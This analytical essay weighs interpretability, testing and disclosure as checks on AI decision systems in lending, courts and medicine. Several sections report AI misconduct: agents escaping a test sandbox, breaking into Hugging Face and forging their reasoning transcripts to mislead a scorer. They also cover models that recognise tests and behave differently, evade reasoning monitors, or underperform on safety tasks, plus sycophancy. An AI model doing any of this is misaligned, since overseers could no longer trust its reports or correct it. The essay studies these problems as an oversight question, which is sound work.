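An incident in July 2026 showed both the value and the weakness of written reasoning. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, compares the reports on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and a message board the agents had used.

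OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical case. But the transcripts seem to have contained the warning signs, since the investigators could use them afterwards.

The agents had also tried to tamper with this evidence. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they researched how to forge, edit or delete them. METR found successful small-scale forgery in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts. Such tampering can mislead a monitor that reads only what a model writes. Reading the model's activations avoids this particular problem because the activations do not pass through the transcript.

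Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report, so apparently nobody read the models' activations. Interpretability tools might not have worked, since the DeepMind team had written that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods in complex environments. The investigators could not try them because METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not either.

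## Whether accuracy and testing can stand in for understanding

If nobody understands a network well enough to explain its decisions, a bank or hospital can replace the network with a model simple enough to follow, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. It can also keep the network and rely on tests, which the reliability view allows. Replacing the network is attractive only if the simpler model is nearly as accurate, and relying on tests is attractive only if they predict how the network will perform in use.

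### Readable models on criminal records

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict on structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of earlier arrests. She argues that complex methods have little advantage over simple ones on such data once an analyst has prepared it properly.

Her best-known example compares short lists of rules with COMPAS, the secret program that many US courts use. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that the rule lists correctly predicted whether people would reoffend within two years 66.5% of the time, against 66.0% for COMPAS. Results varied by almost two points between test sets, so the two were effectively equal. This shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret formula. But because experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, the result doesn't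 show that a few rules can match the best opaque models.

Rudin and three colleagues made the harder comparison (Wang, Han et al., 2020, *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*). They used 1,956 records from Broward County in Florida and about 250,000 from Kentucky to predict six kinds of reoffending, over six months and over two years. They scored each model by its *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. An AUC of 0.75 means that, given a random person who reoffended and a random person who did not, the model rates the first as higher risk 75% of the time. Guessing at random would score 0.5.

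For the two-year predictions, the best readable and best opaque models differed by 0.3% to 1.7% in Broward and by 0.7% to 0.9% in Kentucky. In Kentucky, the opaque program XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the best of the standard methods on every task. A gap of 0.9% means XGBoost ranked at most about nine more pairs per thousand correctly.

The simplest model for Broward is a table of points. A person gets one point for being 31 or younger, one for at least four earlier misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. The risk of reoffending within two years is then

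risk = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points))

which gives 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. A defendant can check this with a pencil. If the court has counted a charge from four years ago as recent, he can see that correcting it takes him from 50% to 27%.

But the readable models that came closest to XGBoost were mostly of a more elaborate kind, which people can read one graph at a time. The most readable models did not come as close. In Kentucky the points tables did worse than the other readable models, and in Broward single decision trees did worst throughout.

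### Additive models and the 2026 benchmarks

A *generalised additive model* gives each input its own graph and adds up the results. For a loan, one graph shows how many points each level of income contributes, another shows the same for debts, and the total determines the estimated risk. The applicant can look up her own debts and see how many points they added.

Additive models cannot represent every rule. In the staircase light example from the hand-computed network, the light should be on (1) when exactly one switch is up and off (0) otherwise. In an additive model, the first switch contributes a₀ when down and a₁ when up, and the second contributes b₀ when down and b₁ when up. The light is off when the switches match, so a₀ + b₀ = 0 and a₁ + b₁ = 0, and the four numbers add up to 0. The light is on when the switches differ, so a₀ + b₁ = 1 and a₁ + b₀ = 1, and the same four numbers add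 up to 2. They cannot add up to both, so no additive model can follow this rule.

The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) partly avoids this by adding terms for selected pairs of inputs, but combinations of many inputs remain a problem. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy on datasets where such combinations dominate, though they remain competitive on tabular data (data arranged like a spreadsheet), particularly on small datasets.

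Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that EBMs outranked XGBoost on average across regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity such as a price.

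Opaque methods have since become much stronger competitors. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public ranking based on 51 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, so a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. By November 2026 the ranking in *TabAbax* (2026) covered 99 methods. The top methods were neural networks already trained on many tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training.

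| Method | Elo rating | How often it should beat the EBM | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (opaque network) | 1,957 | 98% | 4% |
| XGBoost (opaque, many trees) | 1,359 | 65% | 18% |
| EBM (readable) | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| Linear model (readable) | 988 | 18% | 34% |

The figures for XGBoost, the EBM and the linear model are for tuned versions that combine several fitted models. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, scores 1,220.

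Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against XGBoost, the kind of opaque model that was standard when she made the claim. On the 38 classification datasets, where the task is to sort cases into groups such as "will repay" and "will not", XGBoost should beat the EBM only 59% of the time. The EBM nearly always loses to the best networks of 2026. But Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a method can lose almost every time by very little. The last column of the table is more useful here. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.90 on some dataset, cutting its shortfall from a perfect score by 21% would raise the AUC to about 0.92. That gain would matter to a bank with a million customers, but it is much smaller than the difference between a good model and a useless one that talk of a trade-off can suggest.

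These averages hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) scores models by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression, a simple weighted sum converted into a probability, scored 0.782 against 0.815 for XGBoost. On another, it scored 0.476 against 0.942. A decision tree scored 0.844 on the second dataset, so someone who had tried only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated how much performance they would lose by using a readable model.

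*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets to learn which methods suit which kinds of data. EBMs and short formulas found by computer search generally did best at predicting quantities. For sorting cases into two groups, the study found no stable ranking, and the measurable properties of a dataset did not predict which method would do best. Lending decisions usually involve sorting cases into two groups, so a bank has to try several methods on its own records, some of which will take much longer to train than others.

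Researchers in lending still describe a real conflict between accuracy and interpretability. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) contrasts logistic regression, the traditional choice, with tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which predict better but are harder to interpret. Logistic regression is one of the weakest interpretable options, though, and the EBM falls between it and the ensembles. A bank that cites the conflict to justify an opaque model should be able to say how much accuracy it would lose by using the best interpretable model it tried.

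Readable models also help people find errors in the data, an advantage that benchmarks miss because they hold the data constant. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair notes and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. When the data stayed the same, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team read a model, noticed something wrong with the data, corrected it and trained again. The most accurate models they ended up with were also simple.

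### Images and language

None of this helps much with images. An additive model of an X-ray would have a graph for each pixel, but the brightness of one pixel means nothing without its neighbours. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in accuracy for images, and that interpretability is much harder to define for them. She argues that developers can still build in some interpretability, for example by having a network compare a new image with known cases. A doctor can then see which earlier case the new one resembles, but much of the calculation behind the resemblance remains as hard to follow as before.

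The gap between readable and opaque models is even wider for language tasks. Nobody has a points table that can summarise a contract or write a program, so allowing only readable models would rule out these uses. Anyone who wants them has to rely on testing and whatever partial understanding interpretability research can provide.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a developer tries a system on 3,000 cases that are representative of its future use, and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean record is

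(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

A system that fails once in a thousand cases would pass all 3,000 tests with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05, and a worse system would pass less often. If no test fails, statisticians can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

A failure rate of 0.1% comes to 10,000 failures over ten million decisions. The tests can't rule out that many, though the true number could be zero. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 tests would raise the bound from 0.1% to roughly 0.16%.

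The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across all patients. If 150 of the 3,000 test cases were patients with asthma, the absence of failures shows only that the failure rate for them is below about 2%. A group that makes up one in a thousand cases would supply about three test cases, with a 5% chance of supplying none.

All of this depends on the test cases being representative. Wang and colleagues trained models on Kentucky's records and tested them in Broward, and vice versa, and found that they did not generalise well. Age, one of the strongest predictors, was related to reoffending differently in the two places. The researchers recommend training models where courts will use them and updating them over time. Yet US courts commonly apply the same risk scores across states for years. The 3,000 tests don't show how accurate a model will be in a new county, and their results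 may become outdated in the original one.

Before a lending model is released, a bank can test it only on people it has already lent to, because it does not know whether anyone else would have repaid. The tests therefore leave out the applicants it used to refuse, the group for which it most needs to know whether the model is right.

### Good scores that hid a fault

The standard warning about test scores comes from a 1990s project on pneumonia, which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The project aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network had the best results, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, learned a rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

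The pattern was real because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the pattern to send them home would have removed the care that kept them alive. The researchers could not tell whether the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they chose the less accurate logistic regression. When Caruana's team later fitted an additive model, they could see the pattern in its graph for asthma and correct it by hand.

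More testing on the same hospitals' records would not have revealed this fault. Asthma patients in those records did survive more often, so the tests would have counted the network's low-risk ratings as correct. The tests measured how well the network predicted deaths under existing care, but doctors needed to know what would happen if they changed that care.

Rudin reports a related case, in which Zech and colleagues found that a network analysing X-rays was responding to the word "portable" printed on some images. The word describes the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs. Using it can still raise test scores where sicker patients tend to be X-rayed in bed, but that advantage disappears in a hospital that labels its images differently.

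The American company Epic sold hospitals a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays. The program's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it by then.

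Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes that Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, so too little data can't explain the difference. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A model can be good at predicting what a hospital will charge for but much worse at identifying patients who are about to become ill.

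Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, which an expert could have read if Epic had published it, so the opacity was organisational, though people often cite the case as a failure of black-box AI. Outsiders exposed the problem by testing the model with their own definition of the disease. The case therefore supports independent testing at least as much as interpretability. The pneumonia case is a stronger argument for understanding, because even an honest and independent test on past records would have given the wrong answer there.

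### Where testing was enough

AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how well testing can work without an explanation of the network. In 2020 it won a regular competition in which biologists compare their models' predictions. Beisbart reports that it has since predicted more than 200 million structures, and that comparisons with data show that a high fraction of them are highly accurate.

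Predictions of protein structure are easier to test than predictions in medicine or lending. Laboratories can determine a protein's shape without the model's help, so there is a right answer to compare with. Predicting a protein's shape also doesn't change how it folds, whereas a patient's chances change when a doctor acts on a prediction. A biologist who doubts an important prediction can check it by experiment before relying on it.

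Sometimes people can check every output, so they do not need to estimate a system's reliability. Beisbart mentions AlphaGeometry, a system that proves theorems in geometry. A mathematician can check each line of a proof without knowing how the system produced it. The same is partly true of computer programs, which engineers can check by running them, although this only tests the inputs they try.

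The applicant's loan has none of these advantages, since checking the model's output would mean lending her the money.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Estimating a system's reliability from a record without failures assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. There is no reason to doubt this for neural networks that read X-rays or models that score credit, because they process each case the same way whether or not they are being tested. Large language models can sometimes detect from a prompt that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Carmakers once deliberately created a similar problem with engine software that reduced emissions only under laboratory conditions.

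Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases, but recognises 95% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Of 3,000 tests, only about 150 could then detect the misbehaviour, and the model's chance of passing them all is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. If it couldn't recognise tests, that chance would be less than one in a trillion. If it passed, the developer would report a failure rate below 0.1%, but the true rate of 1% would mean 100,000 failures over ten million decisions. A model that recognised every test would pass them all, however many the developer ran.

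OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, shows how hard it has become to interpret a good test result. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0%. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested much more often than its predecessor had. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning in general, so it may notice tests more often than it mentions them. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that had early access, concluded that this made its own tests of the model much less informative.

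Astra may simply be better behaved, but the two findings can't show how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. Some of it might not, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more once Anthropic's researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

Reading a model's written reasoning has also become a less dependable check. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when researchers instructed them to. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI says developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning. Transformer quotes OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak as saying that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

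A model might also perform below its ability without its output disclosing this, and a test would then understate what the model can do. In a hypothetical example, a model completes 16% of a set of coding tasks when the instructions describe them as work on making models more capable, but only 10% of equally hard tasks when the instructions describe them as safety research.

Someone who saw only the 10% would take it for the limit of the model's ability. A tester could expose the gap by giving the model the same kind of work under both descriptions, but with 100 independent items under each, a six-point difference could easily be chance. The tester would need about 250 under each for a gap of that size to stand out clearly. The tester also has to think of the right pair of descriptions to compare, and finding no gap between one pair does not rule out a gap between another.

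These possibilities weaken the reliability view's case for systems too complex to read, where it otherwise looks strongest. A test record is much weaker evidence of reliability when the system's behaviour may depend on how it interprets the test. Even today's partial interpretability can help, because researchers who find and suppress a model's awareness of a test can then repeat the test.

### Monitoring after release

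Monitoring a system in use makes up for some of what testing misses, because real cases are representative by definition and far more numerous than test cases. A fault that affects 0.1% of cases has a 5% chance of escaping 3,000 tests. In a system that handles 10,000 cases a day, the same fault causes about ten failures a day, so it should be noticed within the first day or two, provided that somebody can recognise a failure. Monitoring can also detect that conditions have changed, as when a factory closes and a postcode stops being a sign of disease. The developer can then retrain the model or withdraw it.

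But some failures take a long time to appear. A court that uses a new model to predict reoffending within two years has to wait two years to see how well it performs, and by then the population it deals with may have changed. Other failures never appear. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, the record looks the same as it would for a false alarm. A bank's records don't show which refused applicants would have repaid.

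An organisation can fill some of these gaps if it is willing to pay for the information. The bank could lend to 200 applicants chosen at random from those its model would refuse. If 120 of them repaid, it would know that the model was refusing many good customers, perhaps around 60% of the people it turned down. The bank would also lose money on the other 80, which is one reason it might not run the test.

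When monitoring reveals a fault through the harm it caused, it cannot undo that harm. A bank can reopen a refused application, but a patient sent home with untreated pneumonia may already have died. Where mistakes are irreversible, evidence that the system works has to be gathered before release. If past records cannot settle certain cases, those cases need either a controlled trial or someone who understands enough of the model to see what it has learned.

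## Whether complexity or secrecy is the larger obstacle

Outsiders can test a model, study its neurons or count its failures only if they have access to it. Researchers in Michigan could check Epic's sepsis program because a hospital there used it, but defendants could not check the secret formula behind their COMPAS scores. If secrecy causes most of the problems that people blame on complexity, disclosure rules would help more than better tools for interpreting neural networks.

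### How organisations become opaque

Companies that sell decision-making software usually treat the formula as a trade secret, information that the law protects because its value depends on competitors not having it. Public bodies that buy the software often agree to keep the formula confidential. According to Cofone and Strandburg, some public bodies also claim trade secrecy for tools they built themselves.

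Competitors can normally get round a trade secret by inventing it independently or by taking the product apart. A soft-drink maker's rival, for example, can buy a bottle and analyse it. But a credit model produces one decision at a time, and each applicant sees only her own, so a rival has nothing to analyse. The bank also has repayment records that nobody else can obtain, though it collected them cheaply in the course of its business. For these reasons, Cofone and Strandburg think secrecy can protect such a model for longer than the investment in it justifies.

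Organisations also keep systems secret because, like New York's school officials, they fear that people will game them. But some opacity arises without anyone deciding to hide anything. Calo and Citron, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, found that people struggled to challenge automated decisions because the systems kept no record of how the decisions were reached.

When an AI system depends on several suppliers, the information needed to explain a decision can be split among them so that nobody has all of it. Suppose a bank buys its risk scores from a software firm, which uses another company's language model to sort the payments in bank statements. After an update, the model starts to label payments to a bookshop called Lucky's as gambling, and an applicant's score falls. The bank sees the lower score, the software firm sees the gambling label, and the company that made the model doesn't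 know about the applicant. None of them could tell her what went wrong, even though none had withheld anything.

### When secrecy is justified

Disclosure can destroy the pattern that makes a system work. In an example from Cofone and Strandburg, police identify members of a gang by watching a building that only the gang uses, which is very accurate until the gang finds out and moves. Cofone and Strandburg think such cases are rare, because most signs that predict well are hard to fake. A charity looking for committed staff could ask for five years of weekly volunteering, which hardly anyone would do just to get the job. A single afternoon of volunteering is much easier to fake, but it is weak evidence of commitment even when nobody is faking.

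The commercial case for secrecy is strongest when a company has paid to develop an accurate system that competitors could copy. It is weak when the system performs badly, because there is little worth copying. Cofone and Strandburg mention PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen and whose predictions were false alarms 99.4% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the type of crime. Buyers may also be unable to judge the quality of a secret product even after using it, so secrecy can reward companies for the wrong inventions.

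Developers of large language models have another reason for secrecy. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Tran (2026) observes in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that companies present secrecy as a safety measure while it also protects their lead over competitors. In 2023, OpenAI cited both safety and competition as reasons for not revealing GPT-4's size or training data. Both reasons can be true, so outsiders learn little when a company says it has withheld something for safety.

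These are reasons to protect particular details, such as a model's weights, a suspicious address or a customer's records, but they don't justify hiding how often a system is wrong or which people it is wrong about.

### Finding a problem without opening the model

Cofone and Strandburg regard some organisations as agents of the public. The public cannot watch these organisations or easily judge their work. An agent in this position can make too little effort, and it may also concentrate on the mistakes that others will blame it for. An official who releases a defendant may face public anger if the defendant commits another crime, but few people notice when someone stays in jail unnecessarily. Similarly, an employer with plenty of good applicants loses little by rejecting some of them.

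Such incentives can affect which mistakes a system makes. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want organisations to publish their *error profile*, meaning how often the system makes each kind of mistake in each group of people. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and half the applicants in each group are qualified, meaning they would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
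| Qualified and approved | 450 | 410 |
| Qualified but refused | 50 | 90 |
| Unqualified but approved | 50 | 10 |
| Unqualified and refused | 450 | 490 |
| Total mistakes | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

The overall error rate is 10% in both groups, so a bank that published only that figure would appear to treat them equally. But it wrongly refuses 10% of qualified people in group A (50 of 500) and 18% in group B (90 of 500). A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Wrongful refusals make up half of the mistakes in group A and nine in ten of those in group B, and the rest favour the applicant.

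Group B also seems to face a higher bar. About 98% of approved applicants from group B are qualified, compared with 90% from group A. Among refused applicants, about 16% from group B are qualified, compared with 10% from group A. Nobody needs to inspect the model to see this, and the table would not help competitors or dishonest applicants.

Cofone and Strandburg treat a pattern like this as a reason to demand an explanation and, if the explanation is poor, further disclosure. They do not treat it as proof of discrimination, with good reason. Suppose a different model sorts applicants from two other groups into a "safe" band, where 80% repay, and a "risky" band, where 40% repay, and these rates are the same for both groups. The bank refuses everyone in the risky band.

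Group C has 800 safe and 200 risky applicants. Of these, 720 would repay, and the bank refuses 80 of those 720, or 11%. Group D has 500 of each, so 600 would repay, and the bank refuses 200 of those 600, or 33%. The wrongful refusal rate is three times as high in group D, even though applicants in the same risk band repay at the same rate in both groups. The bank could defend itself by showing that these repayment rates are equal, but it might still have to explain why it did not look for a model that better distinguished the people in group D who would repay from those who would not.

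Neither side's argument in the dispute over COMPAS depended on the program's secret formula. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. Among defendants not charged with new crimes within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk, though its overall error rates were similar for the two groups. The program's developer, Northpointe, answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

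Error profiles also require someone to know the right answer, and a lender normally doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that organisations review a sample of cases more thoroughly, or estimate their errors from test data and disclose how they did so. In their view, an organisation that has no idea how often an important system is wrong has failed a basic requirement. Without a sample review or an error estimate, outsiders can still compare outcomes. In the example, the bank approves 50% of group A and 42% of group B. This is weaker evidence than an error profile, because applicants in the two groups might not be equally qualified.

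A dishonest organisation could also choose which cases to show auditors. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik, 2025) describes a technique for selecting data so that an audit does not reveal discrimination. If the bank left 40 of the 90 wrongly refused people out of the sample, the two groups would look much more alike. Auditors therefore need to choose the sample themselves.

### Giving different information to different people

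Cofone and Strandburg prefer public disclosure where possible, but would limit some details to people with less opportunity or reason to misuse them.

| Who receives it | What the bank discloses | Why no more than this |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Error profile, approvals by group, the model's purpose, where the training data came from | Competitors and applicants are members of the public too |
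| The applicant | The main reasons for her refusal | A full list of weak points could help people cheat |
| An independent auditor | The model, code and data, under a confidentiality agreement | The auditor publishes its findings but not the bank's secrets |
| An expert agency | Whatever the agency needs to compare lenders | The records include private financial information |
| A court | Details relevant to a case, under an order limiting who sees them | The other side's lawyers need them, but the public may not |

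US lenders already have to give rejected applicants some explanation. Expert agencies also already review AI products on the public's behalf. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI or machine learning by early 2025. Manufacturers give the agency evidence of safety and effectiveness, and the agency publishes summaries of its decisions and can withdraw a device. Patients benefit from this review without having to understand the devices.

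Disclosure can also proceed in stages. After seeing the 18% in the first example, a regulator might ask the bank for an explanation. The bank might reply that people in group B tend to have shorter credit histories. An auditor could then check how many people from group B were in the training data and whether collecting data on more of them would reduce the gap. If the bank had never tried to do so, the problem would be its lack of effort rather than the model's complexity.

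But auditors and agencies can have interests of their own. An auditor paid by the bank has a reason to keep the bank happy. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that every intermediary creates a new version of the problem it is meant to solve. And few people understand both lending and machine learning well enough to do the work. Auditors from two large firms complained to Zweers and colleagues of too little technical expertise and too little access to the systems they had to assess.

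### What full disclosure would have revealed

One way to compare complexity and secrecy as obstacles is to ask what an expert would have learned about controversial systems from complete access to the model, the data and the organisation's files.

Secrecy was a larger obstacle than complexity in the case of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that his sentencing judge should not have considered a COMPAS score whose formula he could not examine. Loomis and the state disagreed even about how the formula took account of a defendant's sex. The court allowed judges to use the scores, but required written warnings and said that a score must not determine the sentence. Disclosing the formula would have settled the disagreement over sex and shown Loomis how each of his answers counted. Rost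 writes that anyone with statistical training could assess the program if given access. Short rules also predict about as well as COMPAS does.

The Houston school district used a program from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers whose scores were low. SAS kept its calculations secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check them. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim that this was unfair to go to trial. He thought SAS could keep its calculations secret, but that a public body might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district later settled.

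Disclosure would have helped the teachers' experts more than the teachers themselves, because the statistics were complicated. Even with disclosure, a teacher who could prove a mistake might not have got it corrected. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores.

From 2015, an Australian government scheme that became known as Robodebt claimed money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Its central calculation was simple arithmetic. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. Her annual earnings of A$13,000, divided by 26 fortnights, come to A$500. The program applied that average to every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing,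 and calculated that she owed money.

The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people in this way. Journalists and welfare groups had worked out the method by early 2017, so publishing the formula after that would have added little. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that such averaging did not fit the law, but the public did not know this. Disclosing that advice would have mattered most. A tribunal member also ruled in 2017 that debts calculated like this had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings of that type, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn from them.

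The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from different public bodies and pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not reveal the risk model or the indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state said that SyRI did not use deep learning, but the court could not check this. Without full disclosure, the court could not tell whether SyRI made a simple comparison of records or did something much harder to understand, so it could not establish whether complexity was also an obstacle.

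For several hours in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions, including some about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a model. xAI did not say who had made the change, but it began publishing Grok's prompts. If outsiders had been able to read the prompts at the time, they could have found the cause within minutes. They still could not have explained from the model's weights why it applied an instruction about one political topic to questions about baseball.

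In four of these cases, disclosure would have revealed most of what the people affected needed to know, and in the fifth it would at least have shown how complex the system was. But the cases are not a fair sample. Courts and inquiries can expose an unlawful formula or a hidden instruction more easily than a fault that nobody can locate inside a neural network. Four of the cases also began before public bodies used large language models. The cases show that secrecy alone can do great harm, but not that it is the usual cause of harm.

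### How much AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a broader picture of secrecy by scoring companies that build *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. In the latest edition, from December 2025, companies earn one point for each kind of information they disclose, out of a possible 100 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Of these 100 kinds, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects.

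The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 reported on their own practices, and the researchers collected public information about the other six.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that neither xAI nor Midjourney shared anything about its training data, the risks of its models or its efforts to reduce them. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. No company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a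 good test result comes from memorisation.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the questions and raised the standard for several of them. They also added four companies that averaged about 21 points. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the fall would be roughly half as large.

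Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%. Among the six companies assessed in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

All 13 companies assessed build large neural networks, so complexity can't explain why one scores 95 for transparency and another 14. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much each company values transparency. The leading AI companies score near the middle, perhaps because they want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models assessed, such as OpenAI's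 o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much companies can disclose than of what each discloses now.

Publishing a model's weights is not full disclosure either. DeepSeek and Alibaba published weights but scored only 32 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers can study how such a model turns inputs into outputs, but they can't repeat its training.

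### What remains after full disclosure

IBM's score also shows the limits of disclosure. The index assessed IBM's Granite 3.3, which belongs to a family of models that need more than 100,000 neurons to process a single token, according to the inneratom-ai measurements described earlier. An outsider can learn a great deal about how IBM built Granite and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. The index measures what a company publishes, so even a perfect score would not mean that anybody understood the model.

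Tran likewise argues that complete access to a model's weights may not reveal what caused an output. Tran concludes that regulators should rely more on audits, certification and records of how developers made their choices, much as they approve drugs that nobody fully understands. This might satisfy a regulator, but it does not give the loan applicant a reason for the decision.

A case from April 2025 shows how little a company may know about its own model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In an unusually frank account, OpenAI said that several changes, which had looked useful separately, might together have caused the behaviour. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Outsiders could learn from this which decisions to question, so the account could reduce organisational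 opacity. But it did not trace how the changes had altered the weights, and the model remained training-opaque.

Rost thinks the kind of opacity changes as systems become more capable. He compared six arrangements for governing AI, from the COMPAS sentencing software to the voluntary promises of leading AI companies. In his view, disclosure would largely solve the problem with COMPAS, but not with models that can recognise a test and change their behaviour. Even if a developer published every test result and every line of code, the public would not know how such a model behaves in ordinary use.

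Rost offers this as a hypothesis, because he made all the ratings himself and the most capable systems in his sample also had the weakest rules. He says it would count against the hypothesis if disclosure could make a highly capable system transparent. The Grok incident is a partial example, since a very capable model misbehaved for a reason that anyone could have read in its instructions. So which obstacle matters more depends on both the system's capability and whether the cause of its behaviour is something a person wrote or something the model learned.

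### How each kind of opacity excuses the other

People who hear that nobody can explain a network may stop asking for facts unrelated to its inner workings. Cofone and Strandburg warn that organisations can use technical opacity as "cover" for withholding a system's purpose, its training data or its errors. An organisation may even choose an opaque model when one that people can understand would do the job nearly as well.

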